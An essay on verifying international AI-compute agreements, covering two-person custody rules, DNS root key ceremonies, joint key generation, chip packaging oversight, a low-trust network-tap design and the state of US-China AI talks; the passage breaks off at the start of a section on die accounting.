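These manuals were written for two members of one organisation, who have passed the same screening and answer to the same courts. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E* (2017), a key-handling manual, warns that departing from its procedures could lead to prosecution under American espionage laws. The main weakness of such a pair is collusion, since a two-person rule cannot stop two people who agree to break it.

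Rivals are much less likely to collude, because one side fears hidden training and the other fears spying, and it is hard to think of an alteration to the chips that would suit both. The host could still bribe or blackmail an individual inspector, a risk each side can reduce by sending inspectors in pairs and rotating them. If the treaty has other members, the two states might also agree to deceive them, which calls for inspectors from a third state.

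Rivals, unlike most colleagues, may have a motive to distract each other from the work. An engineer at the host's plant could ask a question or drop a tray just as an operator loads the burn-in oven. Visitors therefore need two people at each post, one of whom only watches, and either side must be able to stop the line when it loses sight of the chips.

The U.S. Air Force allowed crews to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatened people or the weapon. Between rival states, one side could use a false fire alarm to empty the room. Nobody should have to stay in a burning building to guard chips, so the agreement should allow everyone to leave and then exclude any chips that were out of joint sight. This follows the Air Force's approach of treating the opportunity to tamper as the violation, and it means the visitors would not have to prove that the alarm was false.

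Unequal skill is harder to fix. An expert on seals who has never seen a wire bonder could watch an operator connect a wire to the wrong pad and notice nothing. Under the Department of Energy's rule, he would not count as a second person. The host's staff will nearly always know the plant better than the visitors, so the visitors should train on the same model of machine beforehand. The two sides should also list the wrong acts an inspector at each post must be able to recognise, and test the inspectors by staging some of them.

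Obstruction also becomes more likely, because a store with two locks lets either side block access. A sailor who refused to open his lock would have to explain himself to a commander whom both custodians obey, but an inspector who refuses may be following his government's orders, and no one in the building can overrule him. As with objections to equipment, the parties could set a time limit, after which an unexplained refusal voids the lot and is recorded.

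### How the internet's root key ceremonies work

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect its answers against forgery, and the chain of signatures ends at one key, the root Key Signing Key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers, which publishes its documents as IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority).

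The root key is used only to sign the working keys that Verisign, an American company, uses to sign the top-level directory. This happens about every three months, and Verisign prepares each request a month or two ahead. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the operators hold a ceremony both to produce the signatures and to let the participants witness the process.

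Copies of the key are inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without normally releasing it. The modules are in safes at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among several roles:

- **The ceremony administrator** runs the event and holds a guard key, without which nobody can open the safe deposit boxes normally.
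- **The internal witness** is a trained staff member who attests that everyone followed the procedure. At least two authorised people have to be in the ceremony room at all times.
- **Two safe controllers** each know one combination. One opens the safe with the modules and the other opens the safe with the deposit boxes, and nobody may do both jobs.
- **Seven Crypto Officers** at each site come from the wider technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each has the key to a deposit box containing smart cards that help to activate a module.
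- **External witnesses**, including auditors, observe and attest to what they saw. They need an escort throughout.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven Crypto Officers to take part before a module will use the key. Seven other people hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them are needed to rebuild it. The policy also sets the PIN for every smart card to 11223344 and publishes it, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the people who must be present.

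Before anyone leaves, staff put the equipment and cards into signed, numbered, tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes. Under the policy, a key counts as compromised and can't be used if staff lose the chain of custody for any copy while carrying it between sites, even without proof that anyone read it. A chip treaty could adopt the same rule for trays of chips.

The operators also publish a lot of evidence. For a ceremony on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) has the proposed script, an annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and the logs. The page for the August ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), also includes a certificate for the destruction of two old modules. Few people can attend in person, but IANA invites the public to watch live and read the draft script first (*Root KSK Ceremony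 59*, 2025).

Such scripts are very detailed. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script*, from another operator, is 28 pages long and specifies which menus to open and how to set the laptop's clock. It also requires the administrator to show the laptop's screen on an external display so that others can follow. A similar script for a packaging line would help less experienced inspectors, because they could compare each action with a written step.

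Rivals would have to change the quorum, however. The three-of-seven rule is partly meant to keep a few absences from stopping a ceremony, and the seven officers do not represent opposing sides. Suppose each rival state appoints three officers and any four of the six can open the chip store. Every group of four includes at least one officer from each side, but the host's three officers would need only one careless or corrupt visitor to open it. Requiring two of the three from each side is safer and still allows one absence per side, but neither side can open the store if the other's whole delegation goes home.

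### When ceremonies do not go to plan

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, workers in California were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was ending support for the old model. One lock failed and the safe would not open. The next day, IANA announced in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that a security mechanism had malfunctioned and that the contents were not at risk. Davies (2020), in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, reported that staff had briefed the community representatives on the fault and worked out a repair plan with them.

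APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) is an account by one of those representatives. A locksmith had to drill through the safe, the method the manufacturer recommends. The job took two days instead of the expected few hours. The ceremony needed three outside officers, and three were able to stay for the extra days. They finished on the evening of Saturday 15 February, having skipped some optional steps. The delay did no harm because the operators hold ceremonies well before anyone needs the signatures (at least 33 days under the 2022 procedure).

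The operators handled the failure well, but they were all on the same side. In a treaty, a host might break a lock on purpose as an excuse to open the store. The two sides would have to agree in advance that nobody drills the lock unless both teams are present, and that both teams then check every tray against the register. They would also need spare chips already in use or in storage, so that neither side could use a delay to press the other to skip checks.

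The pandemic strained the system again two months later. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that, under the plan for April, four outside representatives sent in their deposit-box keys and staff would act as their surrogates. When the operators first suggested using the representatives' credentials without them, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that it would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. His objection has some force, since three outside officers are a check on the staff only if the staff cannot act for them. The representatives could still agree to the plan because they trusted the staff and could watch remotely. A rival state could hardly hand over its keys on those terms, so a treaty should suspend work if one side can't attend.

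Smaller departures from the script are common. In a post for LACNIC (2025), a Crypto Officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception since they took up the role two years earlier. In the root ceremonies, the administrator decides what to do about an exception after consulting the internal witness, who also works for the operator, and staff document it. On a packaging line, both teams would have to decide on each exception, and there would be far more of them because the line would run much longer than a ceremony, which takes an afternoon.

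Hardware can also force a change of plan. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the operators generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer's support for their modules had ended. They switched to another vendor's modules and generated another key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the switch to that key took place on 11 October 2026 as planned, though problems had been reported on some systems.

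### What outside witnesses can confirm

Witnesses at a root ceremony can confirm who was there, whether the bag numbers matched the previous record, and whether staff followed the script. When the operators generate a new key, the script requires the administrator to announce its fingerprint, a hash of the key, to the room. A witness who writes the fingerprint down can later compare it with the key IANA publishes and detect whether another key was substituted in between. Anyone can also check the signatures with the public key.

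Witnesses to a key ceremony cannot confirm that the module generated the key at random or that no copy exists. A copied key also produces valid signatures, and people in the room can see only the outside of the module. Remote viewers can study the published operating system, but they must rely on people in the room for evidence that the laptop ran it.

The operators rely on the manufacturer and on outside validation for the security of the module itself. Staff compare a new module's serial number and the number of its shipping bag with information that the manufacturer sends separately. This shows that the right box arrived, but not what the manufacturer put inside it. The 2025 policy also requires modules that have passed, or are undergoing, validation under FIPS 140, an American federal standard. Most of the internet accepts that arrangement, but two rival states would not accept it for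 a verification chip, which plays the same role in a treaty as the module does in a root ceremony.

### Making a key together

The two sides can at least make sure that neither of them chooses the chip's key. The method builds on the one for drawing a fair sample, in which each team commits to a secret number before either reveals it. There is one important change. If the teams revealed their numbers to each other, both would know the key, so each reveals its number only to the chip:

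1. The visitors generate a random string *a* on their own equipment, and the hosts generate a random string *b* on theirs. Each string has *n* bits, for example 256.
2. Each team gives the other a cryptographic commitment to its string.
3. After exchanging commitments, each team loads its string into the chip in a way that the other cannot read.
4. The chip checks both strings against the commitments and combines them by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.
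5. The chip derives its signing key from the result, *k* = *a* ⊕ *b*, and exports only the public key.

The result is completely random if either team's string is. Suppose that *a* is uniform, meaning that all 2ⁿ possible strings are equally likely, and that it is independent of *b*. Pick any string *s* and ask how likely the chip is to end up with *k* = *s*. For each possible value of *b*, exactly one value of *a* gives that result, namely *s* ⊕ *b*. Because *a* is independent of *b*, the chance that it has this value is 2⁻ⁿ. Adding up over all values of *b* gives:

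**P(k = s) = Σ P(b) × P(a = s ⊕ b) = Σ P(b) × 2⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ**

The chance that *k* equals *s* is 2⁻ⁿ for every *s*, so *k* is uniform. This holds however the hosts chose *b*, even if it is all zeros. The chance is also 2⁻ⁿ for each fixed value of *b*, so the hosts learn nothing about *k* from knowing *b*. By the same argument, the hosts are protected if *b* is the random string.

The commitments keep *a* and *b* independent. If the hosts saw *a* before choosing *b*, they could set *b* = *a* ⊕ *t* and force the chip to use any string *t* they liked.

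However, the proof covers only the strings, not how the chip combines them. A doctored chip could discard both strings and use a key that its maker already knows. It could also combine them correctly and keep a copy of *k* to leak later.

Inspectors can catch the first kind of cheating. For chips drawn for destruction, the teams can reveal their strings to each other, work out what the public key should be and compare it with the one the chip exported. Some signature schemes allow a check on every chip. In these schemes, the private key is a number *x* and the public key is *x*·G, where G is a fixed public value. Computing *x*·G is easy, but recovering *x* from it is impractical. The operation also preserves sums, so *a*·G + *b*·G = (*a* + *b*)·G. If the chip adds the two secret numbers instead of using exclusive-or, each team can commit to its own product, *a*·G or *b*·G, and publish it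 once both have committed. Anyone can then confirm that the chip's public key is the sum of the two products, without learning the private key. The proof also works for addition, as long as the total wraps around at a fixed limit.

No check of this kind can show that the chip kept no extra copy of the key or that it will never leak the key through its signatures. The parties therefore still need a trusted chip design and destructive testing of sample chips, even with a good ceremony.

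Letting the chip generate its own key simplifies the procedure and avoids sending a secret string through a cable that someone might tap. But a rigged chip could calculate its key from its serial number and a secret known to its maker. The keys would look random in any statistical test, and the maker could recompute all of them. If both states contributed secret strings to each key, the maker would also need the other side's string.

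The parties could combine the two methods. The chip would generate a number *c* and publish *c*·G before receiving *a* and *b*, and its private key would be the sum of all three. By the same proof, the key is uniform if any one of the three numbers is uniform and independent of the other two. Inspectors could check the public key as before. An eavesdropper who captured both teams' numbers would still lack *c*, and a maker who had rigged *c* would still lack the other side's number. However, the chip would be more complicated and harder for examiners to check.

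### How the chip industry controls packaging and test

The Defense Microelectronics Activity, part of the US Department of Defense, accredits "trusted suppliers" of sensitive military chips for individual stages of the work, including design, fabrication, packaging and test. Suppliers must maintain a chain of custody, prevent tampering and stop outsiders from studying the chips. The department has required accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for its most important systems.

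The scheme depends heavily on American security clearances, so its approval would mean little to a rival. The scheme is also sensitive to who owns a plant. IBM ran the department's main source of advanced chips until 2015, when it sold its factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The sale made American officials uncertain about future access to trusted chips, although the factories had not moved.

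Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, comes closer to what two states might share. When a laboratory evaluates a smart-card chip at a high level of assurance, its staff also visit the sites that design, make, package and test it. They check who can enter, how the plant counts good and rejected dies, and how it destroys scrap, protects keys and ships the product. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, at least at the lower levels, but neither China nor Russia is among them.

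A site audit periodically checks the plant's procedures, whereas witnesses watch a particular lot. The two states could jointly audit the plant months before a run and use the same checklist of doors, scrap bins and network connections to decide where to station their witnesses. Even if an audit finds no problems, its findings hold only if the plant behaves the same way after the auditors leave. That is reasonable to expect of a company that wants to keep its certificate, but not of a hostile government.

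The best-known theft of keys from a chip-card supplier took place through computer networks, not on the packaging line. In February 2015, The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into the networks of Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards. The agencies wanted the secret keys that identify phones to mobile networks, which card makers sent to operators in files. With those keys, an agency could decrypt calls it had recorded. Gemalto replied that an attack had probably happened, but that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

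The agencies could look for the keys outside the SIM cards because a mobile operator needs its own copy of each key. Inspectors on the packaging line would have seen nothing unusual. Verification chips avoid this exposure if the plant sends out only public keys, but the register of those keys still needs protection against false entries. Each team should therefore build its own copy of the register as the chips come off the tester, and the teams should read the hashes of their copies aloud to each other before the shipping container closes.

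## Do AI agreements need chips that both sides made together?

Two states need to watch a packaging run together only if both will rely on the chips it produces, and experts on AI verification disagree about whether both states must rely on the same chips. Some proposals depend on hardware that both sides build or oversee. In the main alternative, each side uses its own chips, and nothing leaves one side's device until the other side has checked it. In either case, the host is the state that owns the monitored data centre, and the visitors are its rival's inspectors.

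### Designs that rely on shared hardware

Harack and colleagues want their proposals to work under unfavourable conditions, so they assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms will let a cheat do more with fewer chips, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. One of their schemes needs recording devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The separate data centre tests the host's explanation without revealing the host's secrets.

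The separate data centre needs processors that both sides trust. Since nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip, Harack and colleagues favour building such chips cooperatively. This is hard because states tend to fear that whatever they reveal to prove compliance will weaken them, and a chip company would similarly worry about letting a rival's engineers study its production line. Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

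The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, lists a similar option in its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements. Data centres would log what their chips do, and inspectors would re-run a fraction of that work on hardware both sides trust.

Proposals for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would seal a small security processor in an enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would allow only work that fits the agreed rules, which the parties could update. The designs would be open so that any state could study them. The enclosure is meant to withstand tampering by a state, which would be hard because the host would have it in its own building for years.

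In a paper published by RAND, Baker and colleagues spread the risk over six largely independent methods: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each method had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. To protect the hardware from tampering, they list overseeing its manufacture and destructively examining a random sample. Together, these two measures come close to a witnessed packaging run. They say many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

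### A design in which neither side trusts the other's chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues that researchers should put much less effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. One reason is that microscopes will probably miss a Trojan hidden in a transistor's doping. Another is that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with very simple chips. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because American and Russian inspectors mostly managed with ready-made parts. Cankaya nevertheless adopts the strict rule that no state should trust a chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

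The proposed system works as follows:

1. The visitors install network taps of their own on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes.
2. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host has the original traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. Both sides store the hashes. The host also keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it, with a list saying what each stretch of it was.
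4. Later, the visitors pick some hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own building. There are at least three, one trusted by the host, one by the visitors and one by a third party.
5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI calculation that supposedly produced it, and judges whether the work was allowed.
6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes to both sides, and if they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

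Each side has to trust only its own computer if a verdict is released only when the host's computer and the visitors' computer have produced exactly the same one. The visitors trust their computer to get the right answer, so any verdict that is released must be right. The host trusts its computer to produce the agreed answer and nothing more, so the verdict cannot contain stolen data. The same reasoning applies to the jointly generated key, which was random if either side's contribution was.

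However, this protection lets either side block every verdict by making its own computer disagree. Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve and considers that partly a political question. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post that restates the design for a wider audience, presents distrust as the starting point for such a system, as it was in arms control with Russia.

### How the optical links work

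The only parts that both sides must be able to inspect are simple ones that carry or block light. The simplest splitter is two optical fibres with their glass cores fused so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no circuit that someone could reprogram. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

The visitors send their choice of hashes through a one-way link. It has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end, so the isolated computers have no equipment for sending a reply. The host also fits splitters along the link to detect any light travelling backwards.

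Copying the tap's output does not stop the tap from leaking information through the timing of its signal. If a tap sent 1,000 hashes a second and made each one slightly early or late, it could leak 1,000 bits a second, or about 11 megabytes a day, while every hash was correct. The host therefore passes the signal through a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again with the host's own laser and timing. This erases the hidden message, but the visitors then need to know that the gateway hasn't changed the hashes. Another splitter therefore returns a copy of the gateway's output to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

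Faults are harder to police. A device can signal to its owner by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which blocks the verdict. Cankaya counts this as one leaked bit per fault and wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate. But a device can also choose when to fail, and choosing which one of 1,024 audits to spoil conveys ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At one fault per 1,024 audits, a device could leak a 256-bit key in about 26,000 audits, and Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Limiting faults per day would be much safer than limiting them per audit, and the parties could also release one verdict for a large batch.

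### Running one calculation on different suppliers' chips

Comparing the computers' verdicts protects both sides only if the computers do not share a hidden flaw. Cankaya therefore wants them to use parts from separate sources and share as little software as possible. An earlier system, SAFER PATH, also mediates between banks of untrusted processors, but its prototype had 30 identical cores on a single chip. The prototype demonstrated the arrangement but did not test whether using different suppliers protects against shared flaws.

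Different chips can also give different answers to the same calculation even when nobody has tampered with them. AI chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the answer. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences would cause false alarms, and a dishonest host could hide data in them.

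Cankaya proposes that the host record whatever affects the rounding: the chip model, the exact weights of the AI model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips processed together at each step. Another computer can then imitate the original order of additions, even on different hardware. Cankaya has built an emulator that does this, but describes it as a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed.

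Repeating a large AI calculation at a practical speed takes powerful chips that are too complex to trust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device gives these chips the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so a doctored chip can't simply copy the answer and has to do the calculation to match it.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, might remove the need for these computers by letting the host show that a calculation was done as claimed without revealing its private inputs. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

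Mathematical proofs can show that an AI computation was done correctly, but they are slow to produce. One system that Cankaya cites needed 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). At that rate, proving 300 runs would take nearly three days, and a treaty would probably cover much larger models. These proofs also work with whole numbers, so reproducing the exact rounding of the original calculation is an unsolved problem. Even with such proofs, the parties would still need the taps to show which calculations took place.

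### Can a host accept a rival's chip in its data centre?

The low-trust design places the visitors' taps on the host's network permanently, and gives the visitors' computer access to the host's model weights and customer data during audits. Cankaya accepts that the design can tolerate practically no leakage to the visitors at that point, and thinks that even a few bits could matter. How much a slow leak matters depends on what is leaking. At one bit a second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key in a customer's files would take about four minutes.

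Arms control offers some evidence that a host can accept a rival's equipment. The START radiation detectors are a weak comparison for verification chips, because the host's own staff held them, and only during inspections. CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, is a closer comparison, because the Americans installed it for the long term and used it to image the inside of Soviet missiles. A host would ask how a rival's computer stores the data it reads, just as the Soviets asked about CargoScan's images.

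With a jointly made chip, the host would know more about what was in its building. But the host mainly fears a single spying device, which a modest sample of chips will almost certainly miss. The low-trust design avoids this problem because the host assumes every visiting chip is hostile and focuses on controlling what the chip can send. This is a strong argument for the design if the controls work, but nobody has yet shown that they do against a determined state, and Cankaya asks specialists to look for mistakes.

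### Can the chip be simple enough to inspect?

A tap has a simple job. Cankaya's version reads only the routing information in each packet, hashes the rest without interpreting it, and runs no software. The parties could build it with an FPGA, a chip whose circuit is set after manufacture. Cankaya describes hashing at full network speed on such chips as mostly solved in research, but knows of no commercial product. A small checking device is also feasible. The TrustGuard project prototyped one that checks another processor's work before any output leaves, and described its circuit in only 3,543 lines of code.

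Even with short code, the device is complex, because a tap must turn pulses of light into bits before it can hash anything, and that takes a sophisticated signal processor. According to Cankaya, securing the supply chain of such a processor well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Cankaya also wants the system ready within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. A state that strictly applies the rule about home-made chips could meet that deadline only if it already had a secure domestic supply. Even the United States might have trouble, because most packaging and final-test companies operate elsewhere.

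The parties could relax the rule by buying taps from several suppliers and comparing their hashes, as Cankaya also suggests. A Trojan would then go unnoticed only if it affected all the suppliers' chips in the same way. This would give less assurance than one fully trusted chip, but probably more than a single shared chip would if its maker were compromised.

Separate devices make inspection easier in one respect, because each state needs to satisfy only itself and can use secret methods and equipment. Under a shared design, the two sides have to convince each other, so they can use only examination methods that both can see. With separate devices, the parties are therefore less limited by the published record on chip inspection, which is mostly about older chips.

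### Can guards replace trust in the chip?

Cankaya's design requires a continuous watch on the perimeter, everyone who goes in, the devices they touch and the cables to the taps. Sensors also check the servers for radio or sound signals and send the visitors only an alarm. Inspectors check the optical parts and other equipment at random. Like Harack and colleagues, Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra layer that a capable state might defeat.

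Guards can show that nobody has swapped a tap since it was installed, but not what was inside it at the time. In the low-trust design, the comparisons deal with that problem. Even a flawless shared chip would need guards, because a host could leave it untouched and send the forbidden traffic along another cable.

Whether guarding is practical could depend on the number of sites. If each round-the-clock post takes eight inspectors, an agreement covering 100 data centres with one post each would need 800 inspectors from each side, more than 25 times the largest team allowed at Votkinsk. It could need many more if Harack and colleagues are right to plan for training across many small data centres. Cameras and alarms might replace some of these inspectors, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

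Cankaya argues that the guarding need not be perfect, because a cheat usually wants to stay hidden. A rule from cryptography says that cheating does not pay when:

**p × C > G**

A state can expect to lose by cheating if pC > G, where p is the chance of detection, C is the loss from being caught and G is the expected gain. If C is ten times G, a detection chance a little above 10% is enough. Even a small risk of exposure might therefore deter a state with a lot to lose.

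This argument is weaker when a state could gain a lot by cheating. A government that expected secret AI development to give it a lasting military advantage might accept nearly any penalty. Cankaya also points out that a cheater can rehearse on a replica of the equipment and use only attacks that have worked reliably. And a failed check may have an innocent cause, such as a software error, so a state that is caught can claim a malfunction. The parties would have to learn during trials what ordinary failures look like.

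### What witnessing would add if each side brought its own chips

Joint witnessing would help most with the optical parts. Both sides depend on the same splitters and one-way links, and a factory could make thousands of identical ones. Inspectors could watch workers assemble and pack them, test that light passes only in the agreed direction, and take a random sample home. Because a splitter has no circuit hidden under a lid, they would learn far more from that sample than from a sample of chips.

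Witnesses could also protect each side's devices on the way to the data centre. The visitors need to know that the host has not altered their tap, and the host needs to know that the tap in the rack is the model it examined. The procedure could be based on the START rules for examining, storing and choosing detectors.

Cankaya leaves installation unsolved, including how to connect and power the taps. The power supply matters because a device can signal by varying the current it draws. A joint team could watch electricians fit an agreed filter on the power line, then check that no other cable enters the cabinet.

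A third possible use for jointly made chips is in an extra computer for the audit. If only two computers take part and they disagree, neither side can prove which one was wrong. A third could identify the odd one out, but the two states would have to agree on its supplier. They could make its chips together under the witnessing procedure, and would need to trust it much less than a shared verification chip because no verdict could be released on its output alone. An undetected Trojan could therefore lead them to blame the wrong side, but could not make a false verdict pass. The host would still have to contain the computer's signals, as with any other foreign device.

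### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China are a long way from making chips together. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next exchange, due in November, to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working.

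The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way for either state to check the other's compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described the meeting as warm but without a major breakthrough.

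Outside experts expect slow progress. In an article The Straits Times carried before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, say that binding and verifiable agreements will take a long time, and that AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the information even an incident channel would need. They note that the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, and that China has no single equivalent.

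The dispute over chips is also getting worse. The Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips on the same day that VOA reported on the new supply-chain accord. The accord's signatories, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China said it opposed such closed groups. Beijing may not regard a signatory as neutral, so a neutral country with a suitable packaging plant might be hard to find. The low-trust design suits these conditions better because neither side has to share a factory or hand over chipmaking technology.

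The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, nevertheless recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees particular value in sharing methods of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and would leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings.

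*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is closer to the question of hardware. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The abstract also mentions "mutually trusted R&D on verification mechanisms", but it does not propose that the two countries make or test chips together. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, involving governments and industry.

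Such research could sensibly begin with splitters and one-way links. Laboratories in each country could build them from the same published drawings, exchange samples and try to send a hidden signal through the other's version. They would learn how well the controls work without revealing anything about either country's chips.

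## A witnessed packaging run, step by step

There appears to be no published protocol for jointly witnessed chip packaging. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest, with a list of production safeguards for security processors that would sit beside AI chips. It calls for cameras, on-site staff (for example, one person from each major bloc at any time), tests by someone other than the manufacturer, tamper-evident shipping, and random assignment of finished devices to customers. The list doesn't put these measures in order or cover what to do when something goes wrong. Nobody has tried the sequence below, which combines them with rules from the warhead exercises, the treaties and the key ceremonies.

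The report suggests examining about one device in 1,000, which is too few for a small lot. That rate gives a 63% chance of examining at least one altered device if 1,000 devices have been altered (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but in a lot of 1,000 chips it means opening only one. The example therefore keeps a sample of 50 chips for each side's laboratory.

In this example, the host owns both the test house and the data centres that the chips will monitor, and a foundry in a third country makes the wafers. The chip is a single older-generation die, 4.8 mm on a side, in an ordinary wire-bonded package. Numbers without a named source are illustrative assumptions.

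### Before anyone travels

The two sides first agree on the chip's layout file, the package drawing, the test program, and a list of every machine and tool. Each side keeps its own copies and their hashes. The layout has to be open to both because the laboratories will compare their samples with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise recommends an open layout for its security processor, so that analysts can compare scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design.

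The host could cheat most easily through the test program, because a few extra commands could load a different configuration into every chip on the tester. Both sides should therefore compile the program from the same source on their own computers and check that the results match bit for bit. On the day of the run, the tester should load the program only after one person from each side has entered a code. The host could still have rigged the tester, because neither side will have read all the software that runs it.

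For the tool list, the two sides could borrow the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for inspection equipment, which requires that both parties approve the equipment, that it can't acquire sensitive information, and that it performs only the agreed tasks. The list might specify a transparent vacuum pen, because workers pick up loose dies with these pens and could hide one in a hollow handle.

A dishonest visitor can also exploit this stage by asking for drawings of the plant's machines that would help his own country's industry. If the list closes a month before the run, the host can defer late requests to the next lot without arguing about motives.

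The teams should then rehearse the run with some participants trying to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that specific groups, including intelligence agencies, try to compromise the production process and receive a reward if they succeed. A practice lot with a referee would show how often the inspectors catch cheating, which the UK and Norway never measured. The result would probably overstate the inspectors' ability, since a state that planned to cheat would save its best method for the real run.

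### Wafers in, and an identity for every die

Teams from both states seal a box of four wafers at the foundry and photograph the seals. At the test house, they compare the seals with the photographs before anyone opens the box. If a seal is broken, they set the box aside and open a spare from the same foundry batch, so breaking a seal gains little for a host who wants to swap wafers or a visitor who wants a delay.

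The teams draw lots for the four wafers. One goes to the packaging line, one to each side's laboratory, and the last into a joint store as a spare. The laboratories get plenty of bare dies to practise on, without having to remove them from packages. But the host now has more than a thousand genuine blank dies of its own, and it could alter one and try to carry it back into the line.

The dies on the line therefore need an identity that is hard to copy. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between transistors, so two dies printed from the same mask give different outputs. Digital Content Protection (2025) describes an industrial sequence in which the test house creates each chip's keys when it sorts and tests the loose dies, and lists a PUF among the most effective ways to create them.

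In a witnessed run, the PUF would serve only to identify the dies. During a wafer test that both teams watch, each die would derive a private identity key from its PUF and export the matching public key, which each team would record. After packaging, the chip would have to answer a random challenge using the same identity key. This key is separate from the one that will later sign traffic records.

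This identity check addresses the swap that worries people most, the substitution of a die inside the package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the attacks that make a jointly trusted processor so hard to achieve, and notes that nobody can patch it after the device is in use. But the PUF is one more circuit for examiners to check, and its output drifts with temperature, so a few genuine chips may fail. The two teams should also split between them the code that unlocks the dies for the wafer test. They still need X-rays, because a cheat could put a second die in the same package and let the genuine one answer the challenges.

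### The die account

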